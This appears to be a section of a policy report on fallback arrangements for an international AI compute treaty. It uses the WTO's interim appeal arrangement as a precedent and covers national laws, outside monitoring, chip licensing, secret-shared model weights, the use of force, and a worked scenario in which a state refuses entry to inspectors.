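In March 2020, little more than three months after the Appellate Body stopped working, 16 WTO members agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It rests on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two governments take a dispute to arbitration if both promise to accept the award. Governments had used this article only once before. The award binds both sides without a vote by the other members, so the United States could not block it.

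The founders copied most of the old appeals procedure and changed some of what the Americans had complained about. They added deadlines, word limits and a clearer limit on what the arbitrators may decide.

The United Kingdom joined the MPIA in 2025 because it saw "no immediate prospect" of an end to the impasse (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The UK Joins the MPIA*, 2025). By October 2025 the arrangement had 58 members with 59.5% of world trade (Alchempro, *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*, 2025). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova brought the total to 61 in March 2026, counting the 27 EU states separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, counting the EU as one. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not on the list.

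Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under the arrangement by then, one about Colombian duties on frozen fries and the other about Chinese court orders in patent cases. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that the number of appeals is a poor measure of the arrangement's success. In EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, she pointed instead to the members' promise not to appeal into the void against one another.

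Some evidence suggests that the promise changes behaviour. Pelc compared the trade measures that pairs of countries took toward each other over time. Members seemed to impose fewer harmful measures on fellow members and to take more steps that opened trade, and the effect grew. This early evidence dates from when the arbitrators had ruled on only one case, and countries that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to measure.

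The arrangement could not restore appeals against governments outside it. If Brazil wins a case against the United States, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Pelc finds that countries join mainly because they want to challenge other members' trade measures, and that by that standard the United States has little to gain from stronger enforcement. That may explain why it has been slow to negotiate a repair. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that some WTO members think the substitute should not undermine efforts to restore the original system.

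Much of the WTO's dispute settlement system survived because only one part, the Appellate Body, had failed. Governments had brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). In the two years to March 2026, five panel rulings took effect without an appeal and governments settled eight disputes themselves. Even so, Sumana and Van den Bossche expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025).

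An AI treaty could copy Article 25 by including a clause that lets willing parties continue inspections among themselves without a vote by the others. Arranging these inspections quickly would be harder than arranging trade arbitration, because inspectors need access to the sites, while arbitrators need little more than documents and a meeting room. A trade appeal can also wait three months while diplomats design a new procedure, but a three-month gap in inspections would be long enough for many prohibited training runs.

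### National laws and separate verification

National laws are probably the simplest fallback because they do not depend on the international body. Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, and that ban would remain in force if the protocol's secretariat closed. A national ceiling on AI training could likewise remain until a legislature repealed it, provided the law did not tie the ceiling to the treaty's survival.

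Someone would have to revise the computing ceiling as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points to one method in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update computing thresholds without sending the whole law back through parliament. Enforcement is the bigger weakness, because if the American president told officials to stop checking, Beijing might not find out for months.

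The separate American and Chinese verification in the MIRI draft reduces this problem. Because the technical body shares all its data with both governments, they would have the same records if it closed suddenly, and would at least agree on where the chips had been the day before. If access were unequal, a breakdown would harm the better-informed country less, and that country might even want one.

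Those records go out of date quickly, since parties have to update their chip registers only every 90 days. The two countries would therefore need an agreement to keep exchanging data directly. The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are precedents for this, because they had no international inspectorate. Other countries would be worse off, because they would never have received most of the data.

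Inspectors who lose access to a building could still monitor it from outside. Scher and colleagues describe how this worked under a 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could monitor the perimeter of certain former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside. Similar teams could check that no chips left a data centre and measure the power going in, though they could not stop the owner from sending a finished model out over a cable.

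If inspectors cannot reach a site, each country can still monitor it by national technical means, such as satellites and other sensors. The parties to the MIRI draft promise not to interfere with one another's sensors or hide activities from them. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify what chips are doing from power use alone when a government is trying to deceive the observer. It is much easier to see whether a large site is running, because busy chips give off a lot of heat. Countries could therefore check compliance by satellite more easily if the fallback required an uninspected site to switch off than if it allowed the site to do "harmless" work.

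### A smaller group of willing states

States that still trusted one another could continue inspections without the rest, as the MPIA's members did with appeals. The MPIA's members account for more than half of world trade even without the United States, but an inspection group that included neither the United States nor China would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Its members might still keep some influence through what they supply, such as Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials.

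A European attempt to save the Iran nuclear deal suggests how fragile that influence could be. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, European governments set up a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran without using dollars. Pelc notes that most observers consider it a failure, largely because European banks feared provoking the United States. Chip firms in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also depend on American customers and technology, so they might hesitate to enforce an agreement that Washington had abandoned, even if their own governments wanted them to.

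A group that included one of the two leading AI countries would be stronger, but it would ask that country to stay within limits while its main rival trained models freely. This seems realistic only for a few weeks, or for rules the country would want even if others ignored them, such as security against theft of model weights.

### Licences, off-switches and divided weights

Some fallbacks could be built into the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which each chip is licensed for a fixed number of operations and stops or slows down severely once it has used them. The owner then needs a new licence, which can be delivered on a physical device, so the chip needs no internet connection. If the licensing body disappears, the chips automatically stop or slow down as their licences run out.

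Each licence would have to allow very little computation. At 40% of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so 1,000 chips with month-long licences could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP before any licence needed renewing. To prevent this in a cluster of 10,000 chips, the licences would have to expire in less than three days.

If the licensing body collapsed, AI systems in hospitals and banks would stop working within days. Another authority could take over licences for ordinary use, but those licences would also allow training unless the chips could distinguish between the two. Engineers could probably add a simple check for this to existing chips within a year through a software update. A well-funded government might break the check or forge the licences, and more secure hardware is several years away.

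Forethought's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" includes shared off-switches and divided model weights, mainly to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could read the weights.

Cryptographers have had a way to enforce such a rule since 1979, known as secret sharing. Instead of dividing a huge model file, the project could divide the key that unlocks it. It would turn the key into a number, s, and choose five other numbers at random to form the equation

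f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The first founder receives the value of f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values are enough to work out the equation and therefore s. With only five values, every possible key fits equally well, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about it. (The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock.)

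If the founders stopped cooperating, a locked model would stay locked until six of them agreed to open it, but the data centres would keep running until somebody used a switch. A model in daily use is also hard to lock, because the chips need readable weights to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue more generally that model locking can prevent an unauthorised release but not misuse by the organisation that runs the model.

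The switches are supposed to cover that gap, but if American officials seized a data centre, they could cut the line that carried the shutdown signal from abroad. The chips could instead require a continuous foreign signal and stop when it ended, but then a damaged undersea cable could also shut down the project. Letting any one founder withhold the signal would allow New Zealand, for example, to halt frontier AI for everyone, while requiring five to act together might allow an American seizure to be completed before they could confer.

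### Force as a last resort

If every peaceful fallback fails, the MIRI draft allows sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider such attacks whether or not a treaty mentioned them. They think clear rules make the threat more credible and limit its misuse. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

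An attack could start the kind of conflict the treaty is meant to prevent, and the draft acknowledges that such actions are escalatory. A promise in a treaty that had already broken down would be very unlikely to make China accept the bombing of a data centre near Shanghai, or the United States accept an attack on one in Virginia. The threat of attack will not deter anyone if neither side believes it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so carrying out the threat by mistake could kill far more people than the training run would have.

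The risk of a mistaken attack increases when the body stops working. Under the draft's definitions, AI development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation is assumed to be aimed at superintelligence. If no inspectors remain to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP, a fairly modest run could fall under that assumption. A deadlocked council could not rule on an attack afterwards, and the attacker could decide for itself when the threat had ended.

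Two of the precedents in the draft are discouraging. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after American and British bombing in 1998, and Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after the strikes of June 2025. Force might still make sense against a small state without powerful allies if the evidence were very strong, but it is a poor substitute for inspections between the two countries that matter most.

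### When guards turn the inspectors away

When a treaty's governing body cannot reach a decision, much depends on the default. Suppose two rival countries have agreed to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. One has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s, and each has another 100,000 under inspection elsewhere. One morning, guards at the data centre turn the inspectors away and somebody disconnects the cameras. The treaty requires the host country to switch off any site that inspectors cannot enter, but the council consists of the two countries and can act only if both agree.

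Under one version of the treaty, the limits stay until both countries agree to change them. Under the other, the limits and the duty to switch off end for everyone after 30 days, unless inspections resume or both countries vote to continue. If the host secretly trains with all 10,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed, the site can do this much:

| Time since the refusal | Possible training compute | Compared with the banned amount |
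|---|---|---|
| **1 day** | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 35% |
| **7 days** | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 times |
| **30 days** | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 times |
| **120 days** | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 41 times |

On day 1, the host knows what its chips are doing. The rival knows that 10,000 chips were in the building yesterday, because both governments receive the same inspection records. It can demand an explanation and point a satellite at the cooling equipment. The legal position is the same under both versions, but if the limits can lapse, developers in both countries have a reason to start preparing larger runs.

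On day 7, the host says it found a listening device in the inspectors' equipment. The rival cannot tell whether this is true. The rival's satellite shows that the site is still warm, so the host has not switched it off, but the heat does not prove that the host is training a model there. The host admits that some chips are running and says they serve ordinary customers. It also vetoes a challenge inspection.

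If the limits stay in force, the rival can publish the satellite images, restrict trade and offer to send inspectors from a neutral country. The host has some reason to accept, because delaying brings penalties and doesn't give it a legal right to train. If the limits are due to lapse, the rival has the same options, but the host only has to stall for another 23 days. Any preparations the rival makes in the meantime will look to the host like a plan to break out.

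**Day 30.** If the limits stay in force, the legal obligations do not change. The rival still does not know whether the host has trained a model, and its own companies are asking why they should wait. The rival could suspend some of its own obligations in response to the host's breach, so this default lasts only as long as the rival is willing to keep complying. It still has good reason to do so, because inspectors continue to monitor the host's other 100,000 chips.

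If the limits lapse, they end at midnight, whether or not the story about the listening device was true. Either country can then use its 100,000 chips to perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours, and every other party is free to train as well. Inspectors may still be in the other data centres, but they have no limit to check.

By day 120, if the limits stayed in force and the host eventually switched the site off, it has lost nearly four months of use, worth more than $50 million at a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. If it trained throughout, it may have a model that took slightly more computation than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024. The chip register is out of date, and the rival cannot be sure that all 10,000 chips are still there. The rival could now claim grounds for an attack under the MIRI draft's clause on force, citing heat from the building and a missing report as evidence.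 But the two countries could still repair the agreement. Returning inspectors could count the chips and compare serial numbers, although they might never find a copied model.

If the limits lapsed on day 30, each country has had 90 days of unrestricted training. In that time, its 100,000 chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations, about 300 times the old limit. A dispute over 10,000 chips has removed the limits on 200,000 others. A new agreement would have to deal with models that both countries already have.

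Even when the limits stay, the rival has to follow them while assuming the worst about the barred site. The treaty could let the rival do, under inspection, as much extra training as the site might have done in secret, which would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP after a week. This would remove most of the host's potential gain from keeping inspectors out. But the extra training would also produce a more capable model in a second country, so a government that feared the technology more than it feared its rival would probably prefer not to do it.
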